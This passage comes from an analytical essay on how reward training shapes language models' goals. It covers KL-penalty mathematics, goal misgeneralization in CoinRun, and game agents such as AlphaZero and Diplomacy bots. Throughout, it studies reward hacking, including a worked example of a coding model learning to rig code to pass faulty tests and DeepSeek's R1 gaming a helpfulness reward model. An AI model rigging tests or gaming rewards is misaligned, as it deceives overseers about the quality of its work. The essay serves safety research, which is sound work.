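Ord doubts that this growth can continue cheaply. On OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the computing used to answer each question raised it from about 20% to 80%. When reinforcement learning cost 1% as much as pretraining, developers could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total cost. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Epoch AI had made a related prediction in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, which expected growth to slow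 to about fourfold a year once reasoning training caught up with the largest training runs. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI replies to Ord that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. That seems right, since his estimates rely on a few charts from one company.

Khatri and colleagues provide better controlled evidence. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

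R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. Different training recipes had different ceilings. Each curve holds only for a fixed model and set of tasks. A developer who wants to keep gaining from rewards will eventually need a stronger model or new tasks.

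The share of computing spent on each kind of training is a poor measure of its influence on a model. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as text prediction does. A model trained with equal computing on each could therefore still get nearly all its knowledge from human text. But the little information that rewards provide is entirely about which behaviour scores well, so it could affect the model's aims more than its knowledge.

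Pretraining may also regain some of its share. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model, and that later training therefore accounts for 18 months of gains. The claim about the shared base model comes from SemiAnalysis, not OpenAI. The report also says that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining.

### Training pipelines in 2026

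R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. Developers now do much more of the training in agent environments, where a model can run commands, edit files and see what happens before a check scores the result. The market for training data has moved the same way. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI sells such data, so it has an interest in the trend.

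Cursor's coding models are a well-described example. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on text prediction with an emphasis on code. Cursor then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in a close copy of the product that programmers use. The better the model had become at text prediction, the more it gained from reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, in May 2026, Cursor generated more complex environments and also trained the model's communication style and its ability to match effort to the task.

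Training on outcomes also shapes some text that is of little direct interest to users. Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train Composer 1.5 to summarize its own work when it runs out of space in its context window, then continue from the summary. This can happen several times in one task. If the reward depends on the finished task, training favors summaries that help the model succeed, whether or not a person would find them clear.

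Developers also add rewards from models. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which its earlier model V3 had compared four times each. R1 was therefore trained partly to give answers that V3 would prefer. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. The helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

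After reinforcement learning, developers can use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to combine several trained models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in different domains with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merging them by "multi-teacher on-policy distillation". The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers and learns to give each next token the probability that a specialist would give it. The student can therefore pick up habits that rewards produced in several other models, including unintended ones.

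Training still uses human data at many points. DeepSeek-V4 was pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens, and its developers filtered out mass-produced automatic web text. R1's mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, and its bug-fixing tasks came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Even tests written by a model depended on people. DeepSeek could not obtain the hidden tests for thousands of programming-contest problems, so its model V2.5 wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers then ran existing solutions on these tests and kept the tests that correct solutions passed and incorrect ones failed.

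## What the mathematics of reward training allows and rules out

Developers of reasoning models often use a weak KL penalty or none at all. How this could affect a model's goals depends on what the penalty does, which can be worked out exactly for a simple version of the problem.

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model writes a text x, π(x) the probability that the model in training writes it, and r(x) the reward for it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximises

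E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average reward over texts that the model in training writes. KL(π, π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same texts. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The weight β sets the price of that difference. One distribution achieves the maximum:

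π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by writing r(x) as β · log exp(r(x)/β) and combining the logarithms, which turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Only the last term depends on π, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is π = π*.

The new probability is therefore the old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward. A text with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. If two texts have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however long training goes on.

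### A worked example

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, the reference model responds to a faulty test by rigging its code to pass. Rigged code earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of rigged code by exp(10), or about 22,026, which raises it from 0.0001 to about 2.2. The weight of everything else stays at 0.9999. The total weight is then about 3.2, so the trained model rigs its code in 2.2/3.2, or about 69%, of attempts.

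If the reference model rigs its code only once in a trillion attempts, the same factor raises the probability to about 2 in 100 million. A model that always rigged its code would then have a KL divergence of log(10¹²) ≈ 27.6 from the reference. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 2.76, which is more than the reward of 1. For the behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the penalty would be only 0.92.

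If a developer resets the reference to the latest version of the trained model, as DeepSeek did with R1, the factor applies again each time:

| Probability in the original model | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | More than 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 91% |

Three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at a third of that weight, so repeatedly resetting the reference gradually weakens the penalty. At R1's weight of 0.001, the factor for a single round is exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula fits R1 only roughly, but a penalty that weak rules out almost nothing.

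### The trained model as an updated belief

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the trained model is the revised belief. In the example, the reward acts as evidence of 22,026 to 1 in favour of rigged code, which outweighs prior odds of 10,000 to 1 against it, but not a trillion to 1.

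On this reading, a trained coding assistant is a base model updated on the assumption that its code scores well. It should write like the people in its training text whose code would score well. Those people are usually good programmers, but when the test is faulty, they are the ones who cheat.

Without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward were perfect. Researchers have seen models trained without the penalty become less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation and code generation. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the usual method works because of the penalty and not because it maximises reward. Developers have since trained reasoning models without a penalty, which is evidence against that conclusion, at least for tasks with a single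 right answer.

The exact Bayesian result also requires an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that such penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. PPO, the source of GRPO's clip, also limits the KL divergence of each step without an explicit penalty. The paper says the Bayesian result probably doesn't hold exactly for these implicit limits and is only suggestive of what happens in practice.

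### What the model has to try first

The formula describes the best possible model, which actual training may never reach. Training can reward only what the model writes, so a text that never comes up has no effect on training.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. A behaviour with a constant probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt would appear about 530 times. At 1 in a trillion, the chance of it appearing even once would be about 1 in 190,000. The 91% in the table therefore depends on a search far more thorough than any real training run.

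Very rare behaviour can still become common in stages. If a solution takes forty separate choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get all forty right about once in a trillion attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the same choices a few at a time, and this raises each one to 95%, the model will get all forty right about 13% of the time. Pass@k experiments and long runs such as ProRL try to measure whether training achieves this in practice. A strange goal could grow in the same way, but only if each step towards it earned reward or occurred alongside something that did.

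Training without the penalty still depends on what the model already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, with no penalty and a reward of either 0 or 1, an idealised version of training ends at the perfectly scoring model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 6% of attempts, by method B in 3% and by method C in 1%, and fails in the rest. The nearest perfect model removes the failures and keeps the methods in the same proportions, so it uses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The proof assumes, among other things, a convex family of models (roughly, one in which any blend of two models is also available), a condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

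The penalty matters more when rewards differ slightly. If one test in a hundred is faulty, an assistant that aims to pass tests scores 0.01 more on average than one that aims for working software. If the model chooses between these two aims at the start of each attempt, the formula with β = 0.1 raises the odds of the test-passing aim by only about 10%. With β = 0.001, it multiplies them by 22,026. With no penalty, the test-passing aim should eventually replace the other completely, if training lasts long enough and the model sometimes acts on that aim to begin with.

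### How far reward training moves a model

Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how much training changes models in practice. They trained copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned by GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others learned by imitating answers from an outside source. The GRPO copies improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same. The imitation-trained copies reached similar skill only by losing much of what they could do before.

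How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less accurately.

To find out why reinforcement learning moved the models less, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to the original than the two that used fixed answers from elsewhere, whether or not they also pushed it away from wrong answers. But in the digit experiment, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the examples were the correct answers closest to what the original model tended to produce.

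This is evidence that training on outcomes doesn't weaken the anchor to human data, or at least doesn't weaken it more than imitation does. But the benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so a change in motives could have gone unnoticed. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it typically changed between 5% and 30% of the weights. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights stayed the same. Imitation training left only 6–15% unchanged. About 60% of the weights that changed in one reinforcement learning run also changed in another with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance. A KL penalty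 had little effect on how many weights changed.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that is too coarse to register very small changes. When the team repeated its own training in a 32-bit format, the models performed equally well and every weight changed. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore give good evidence that most changes are tiny, but weaker evidence that training leaves most of the network unchanged. Small changes to a large model's weights can still produce large changes in its behaviour, as the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out.

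### One bit per episode

Another possible limit on goals is how little information the reward contains. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and it provides that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, each result provides about 0.0015 bits on average. For comparison, Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has room to store about 3 bits for every token it was trained on.

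*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, tests whether reinforcement learning can work with relatively few adjustable numbers. LoRA freezes a model's weights and adds to each weight matrix W a trainable product BA, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA had 3 million adjustable numbers, and the model learned as well with it as when all its weights could change. By the same count, R1-Zero's training provided 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a small LoRA add-on could reproduce its results too.

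*TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta's AI laboratory, reports a more extreme case in which a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on grade-school mathematics after training changed only 13 numbers. Much of the skill was probably there before those numbers changed, because Qwen2.5's pretraining included data that improves mathematics. Thinking Machines had avoided Qwen2.5 in its main comparison for that reason.

Despite these low figures, reward training can provide enough information to give a model a new goal if the model can already represent that goal, because training then only has to select it. Twenty bits are enough to pick one goal out of a million. About 13 bits can make a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 nearly certain, and about 40 can do the same for a probability of 1 in a trillion. A shortage of bits would matter only if training had to build the goal from nothing.

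*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that rewards can quickly improve a model at a task that needs only a small change from the base model, but could not teach it a language from scratch. The essay attributes this efficiency to rewards carrying information only about success at the task, and it assumes that the reward is correct. When the reward is incorrect, its few bits of information are equally effective at teaching the model whatever earned the score.

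A bit of information about whether the model succeeded doesn't necessarily tell us about its goals, though. If two goals lead to the same score on every training task, even 5.3 million scores contain no information about which of the two the model has.

### Why the reward leaves the goal open

With correct tests, all three coding assistants earn the same reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a simpler example. An agent receives a reward whenever it reaches a certain place, which contains the only red object. Training that favours high reward then favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

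Turner uses this example to argue against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that value reward itself, meaning agents that would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot puts litter in a bin because it has recognised litter, training strengthens its tendency to recognise and collect litter. Training would strengthen a concern with reward mainly if the robot was already acting on that concern.

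Critics on the forum where Turner posted the essay replied that his argument works only if reward always matches success at the task, because wherever the grading is wrong, training will favour a system that understands how its work is graded. Turner allows that training on many kinds of task might help such a system, since solving mazes and writing sonnets use different skills but thinking about reward could be useful for both. He limits his argument to methods of the same broad type as GRPO and does not analyse agents that begin as pretrained language models. This gap is important because a language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards before its first episode.

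Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also prove, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that an observer trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour will be left with many possibilities, even with unlimited data about perfect behaviour. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 1 + c for A and 1 − c for B. The action's average reward is 1 under both functions, whatever c is, so agents that maximise them make the same choices.

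If both agents move to a place where the action always leads to B, the action is still worth 1 under one function, but under the other it is worth 1 − c, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, the inferred reward could give those actions any value. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action, as it does in the example.

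Like the observer's inferred reward, a model's learned goal isn't determined by behaviour alone. Perfect behaviour in training is compatible with goals that call for completely different behaviour elsewhere. Neither the theorem nor the counting argument shows that such goals are likely. The KL formula gives some reason to think they are unlikely, because behaviours with equal reward keep their old proportions. If a base model usually codes like a conscientious programmer and seldom like a cheat, and both pass the tests, the reward doesn't shift the balance between them. An ambiguous reward therefore leaves more room for the base model's habits to persist than one that slightly favours cheating.

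### The dispute over closeness to the base model

Some forum writers use this mathematics to explain why recent AI systems seem milder than earlier theory predicted. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine brings about whatever outcome its owner requests, by any means. When asked to get the owner's elderly mother out of a burning building, it gets her out by blowing up the building. One writer said that game-playing models of the 2010s often found such solutions and that language models rarely do.

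That writer suggested that the training algorithms might be part of the reason. Since about 2001, designers have increasingly limited how much each update changes the probabilities of an agent's actions, as the clip in PPO and GRPO does. An agent that moves away from ordinary behaviour in small steps will carry the mother out through the front door, unless something like an explosion has already earned it a reward.

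Another writer replied that a KL penalty mostly prevents gibberish and does little to restrain a model's plans. A model could write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is blatant reward hacking. Arithmetic supports this reply, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of contributions from its tokens. If one token determines whether the model rigs a test, raising the probability of rigging from 1% to 99% contributes about 4.5. A barely noticeable change of style might contribute 0.01 per token, or 10 over a thousand tokens. The penalty can therefore be larger for a slight change of tone than for a decision to cheat. The first writer had already conceded that people really want to limit change in outcomes, which is different from change in actions.

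The tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues found in training on a model's own attempts is a better candidate explanation than an explicit penalty, because it is present even when developers leave the penalty out. But small steps are reassuring only if training starts from a good place, since an agent that begins with random play can also reach a bizarre strategy in small steps. This suggests that imitating people matters more than the algorithm, a possibility the first writer also raised, along with scale. Neither writer reported an experiment that would separate these causes, and the claim that such failures have become rare was based on an impression rather than a count.

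### From texts to goals

These results all concern the probabilities of texts, and models with different goals can produce the same text. If two coding assistants write identical code on every training task, the KL divergence between them on those tasks is zero, even if only one of them would rig its code to pass a faulty test. A model can also have a large KL divergence from its base model without its goals having changed. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, for example, must have increased its KL divergence, but it does not indicate a new goal.

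Staying close to a base model also doesn't ensure good behaviour, since a base model can write as a swindler or a murderous computer. Language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so the formula makes some goals much harder to reach than others but doesn't completely exclude any goal that a model could express in writing.

All the results in the worked example followed from two starting probabilities, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a trillion. To apply the same calculation to a goal such as pleasing the grader, researchers would need to know how often the base model acts on that goal. Sampling its text gives only a rough idea, because a model with that goal would mostly write the same things as an honest one.

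## Game agents trained without human data

A language model begins its reward training with habits learned from people. Game-playing networks can instead start from random weights, so they show what training on outcomes does without human data. Some of these agents have beaten the best human players. For each, we can ask whether training produced a new strategy, a new goal or both.

### AlphaZero

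DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

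Before each move, AlphaZero runs a search that simulates hundreds of continuations. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that lead to positions with high estimates, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, which AlphaZero uses to choose its move. These are usually better than the network's original probabilities because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends.

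Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small charge for large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it, while π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network gave to move a. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but 400 of 800 simulations begin with it. Training pushes the network's probability towards 50%. If the player who made the move goes on to lose, training also lowers the network's estimate of that player's position, which makes later searches less likely to favour the move. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

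AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, although it was using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a champion shogi program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

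AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. It also independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played each of them often during training.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play. AlphaGo Zero still reached a superhuman level, so human games were not necessary for strength. Learning from human games also did not prevent AlphaGo from finding new strategies. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a strong move, now known as move 37, that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

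None of this changed the goal, because the rules of each game define winning and the search chooses moves predicted to lead to a good result. The only change came from the designers, who had AlphaGo Zero maximise its probability of winning and AlphaZero maximise the expected result, which also takes draws into account. If they had reversed the sign of the result, the same algorithm would presumably have learned to lose. AlphaZero supports the claim that developers can aim for any goal they can score exactly, but it is not an example of training that produced a goal nobody chose.

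### Human and non-human ideas about chess

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to test whether a network that has never seen a human game represents human chess concepts. A probe is a simple formula trained to calculate a concept, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, from the activity in one layer of the network. The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded games. Their concepts included the components of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 others that they programmed themselves. They trained probes on every layer at many stages of the network's training and, for comparison, on the raw board and on random targets.

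AlphaZero's network had learned many human chess concepts. Probes on its later layers could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from 64,000 training steps onwards, out of a million. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from the number of pieces on each side, and the piece values they obtained were close to those in beginners' books. Material mattered first in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, independently noticed a similar order when he compared games between early versions of the network.

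A probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find or missing. Still, the results show that a system can arrive at human concepts without human data if those concepts help with its task. For example, a network can rediscover king safety from game results alone because it helps win chess games. That makes it less likely that a model which moves away from human text will lose every human way of thinking. But the argument does not extend easily to motives such as kindness, which chess does not reward.

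McGrath and colleagues also compared four separate training runs. After the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of the resulting networks gave one reply for Black probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a different reply 89% and 86%. According to chess theory, the two replies are about equally good. Different random numbers in training therefore produced different habits, but all four networks were still playing for the same result. Similar variation among language models would not by itself show that the range of their goals had grown.

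Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. To look for others, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search selected with worse ones it had explored, and looked for a pattern of activity that was consistently stronger in the selected continuation. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another AI agent improve at similar positions, and novel, meaning that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in a sample of grandmasters' games. They searched two late layers because, in an analysis of 17,184 positions, the activity there varied in more independent ways for AlphaZero's games than for human ones.

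In one example, most strong players would capture on the side of the board where Black's king is exposed and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and slowly regroups on the other side. The researchers found that only this plan kept White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions like this one, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted further positions. They matched AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. The sample is small, and the score measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in competition, but the grandmasters' comments also indicated that they understood the plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional principles, so grandmasters could find them new and still understand them.

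Schut and colleagues write that the final goal of every plan is the best possible result, while intermediate aims, such as capturing a particular piece, depend on the position. AlphaZero had new strategies and intermediate aims, but it had the same final goal as anyone who plays to win.

### Conventions that people do not share

Chess is also an unusually easy case because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. There may be several equilibria in such a game, but a player does not need to know which one the opponent has learned. Let u(x, y) be White's average result when White uses strategy x and Black uses y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

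u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

Each step holds because one player is already making the best reply. For example, y is Black's best reply to x, so White cannot do worse if Black switches to y′. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four results are equal. White can therefore learn x in one training run and play against a Black player who learned y′ in another without getting a worse result.

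This is no longer true when players have to cooperate. In Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to study cooperation, two cooks make onion soup in a cramped kitchen. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), both receive the same reward for each soup they serve, and if both try to enter the same square, neither moves. Two cooks who meet in a corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their right. Both conventions are stable, because a cook who breaks either one alone gets stuck. A cook who learned to step left will block one who learned to step right, even if both are perfectly skilled and want the same thing.

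An agent that trains only with copies of itself will settle on some convention and never learn to deal with other conventions. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did very well in Overcooked with copies of themselves. With a model that imitated people, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. They also did worse with real people, though the difference was smaller. The agents designed for people did better mainly because they adapted to their partner's actions.

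Human data may not be the only remedy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent that prepares for partners who follow different conventions. In one kitchen in a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner.

This kind of variety helps an agent deal with different ways of earning the reward, but not with a partner who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a version of the game with both onions and tomatoes, in which a human partner dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of skilled partners ignored this preference and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. The agent did this because it had learned only from partners who pursued the reward in the rules and treated the human as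 one of them, not because it had a goal of thwarting the human.

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which players both cooperate with and betray each other. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players give their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must guess each other's intentions from their moves. The game is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so the argument about interchangeable equilibria does not apply.

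Earlier agents learned from people. DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained on more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then trained an agent called DORA with no human games at all. In a two-player version, DORA defeated top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. (It was far from perfect, since an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.)

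In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If the two agents were equally good and shared the same conventions, the single copy would score about 14.3%, or one seventh.

| Single copy | Six opponents | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot, a stronger agent based on human data | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
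| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human games, then trained by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The matches between the two DORA runs are better evidence of incompatible conventions than DORA's low score against SearchBot, which could just mean that DORA was weaker in the full game. Both runs used the same method, yet each agent did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman performance in seven-player Diplomacy, because an agent can play very well within conventions that nobody else follows.

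The agent that began with human games was far more successful among human-like opponents. It did best when the researchers froze the part of the network that proposed moves after it had learned from human games, and stopped training early. Staying close to human play helped because the other players were humans or agents that play like them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later built this into training by penalizing the agent for departing from human-like play, the same idea as the KL penalty for language models.

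Training these agents through self-play instead of on human games changed how they treated other players, including whom they supported and when. But the reward still came from the same game, and different conventions explain the results without any change of goal. An agent that fails to support an obvious ally may look hostile to a human player when it has only learned a different way to cooperate.

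### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun provides a better example of an unintended goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces this simple video game, in which the player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. The reward was correct in every training episode, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the two were always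 in the same place.

Whether "goal" is the right word depends on how flexible the agent is. It reaches the end of levels it has never seen, timing its jumps differently each time, which so far fits the definition of a goal. But the end was always to the right, so the agent might have learned only to keep moving right while avoiding whatever would kill it. Testing it on a level where the path to the end first leads back to the left would help show which it learned. If the agent ran into a wall and stayed there, "habit" would be a better description. By the same standard, there is much stronger evidence that AlphaZero has a goal, because it changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it.

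It is also hard to tell whether the agent was seeking the coin at all. In the 2021 experiments, even agents that had seen coins only at the end missed the coin less often than a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a company's retest, the standard agent also had a small advantage, of 3.63%. *CoinRun* suggests that this agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent that survives longer will run into more coins without looking for them.

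I would call what the agent learned a goal only in a weak sense. Even so, CoinRun is the reverse of AlphaZero, since running and jumping to the right is an ordinary strategy, but it served an outcome the designers did not want. That outcome was not strange, since anyone who had watched the training levels could have guessed it, much like the top-right corner in the maze with the cheese.

A modest change to training corrected it. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also went for coins placed elsewhere. In the original experiments, the problem became less common as researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. This worked because the researchers knew which two things the agent was confusing. With a language model, developers may not know which coincidences in the training tasks to remove.

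### What carries over to language models

AlphaZero's consistent pursuit of winning is weak evidence about the goals of language models, because AlphaZero could hardly have had any other goal. Its input was a stack of 8-by-8 grids showing recent positions, along with a few facts such as whose turn it was. Language models learn about programmers, tournaments and their own training from text, but AlphaZero had no way to represent any of these, so it could not learn to please a grader instead of winning.

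The rewards were also exact. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, whereas a test of a program can be wrong, as in the Fibonacci example. CoinRun shows that an exact reward does not guarantee the intended goal. Even if developers corrected every faulty test, a coding assistant could still learn to care about something that had merely accompanied good code in training.

AlphaZero's rapid invention of strategies is harder to reproduce with language models. Its search used the rules to work out exactly what each move would do, which gave the network a target for every move as well as for the final result. GRPO usually provides one score for a whole attempt, and most real tasks have no perfect simulator. The lesson about conventions should carry over better, since language models that train with copies of themselves could also develop habits that work only among those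 copies. Unlike DORA, however, they would start with many shared conventions from human text.

The largest difference is that a language model starts with many goals learned from human text. When two goals earn the same reward, a randomly initialised network will learn whichever its architecture and training make easier. In CoinRun, that was reaching the end of the level. A language model has already learned that people in such games usually want the coin, and by the KL formula, equal reward for both goals would not shift it away from the coin. Human text could therefore lead the model to the intended goal where a random network would miss it. But that text also describes players who care only about their score, and a random network has no such example to follow.

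## Tests of whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their base model

AlphaZero learned strong moves without training on human games. Training language models on outcomes might also produce new abilities, or it might only make a model more reliable at what its base model could already do sometimes. To test this, researchers have a model attempt the same problems hundreds or thousands of times before and after this training.

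### Pass@k with two problems

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 50% of its attempts and B in 0.5%. After training, it solves A in 95% of its attempts and never solves B.

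| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 48% |
| 6 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

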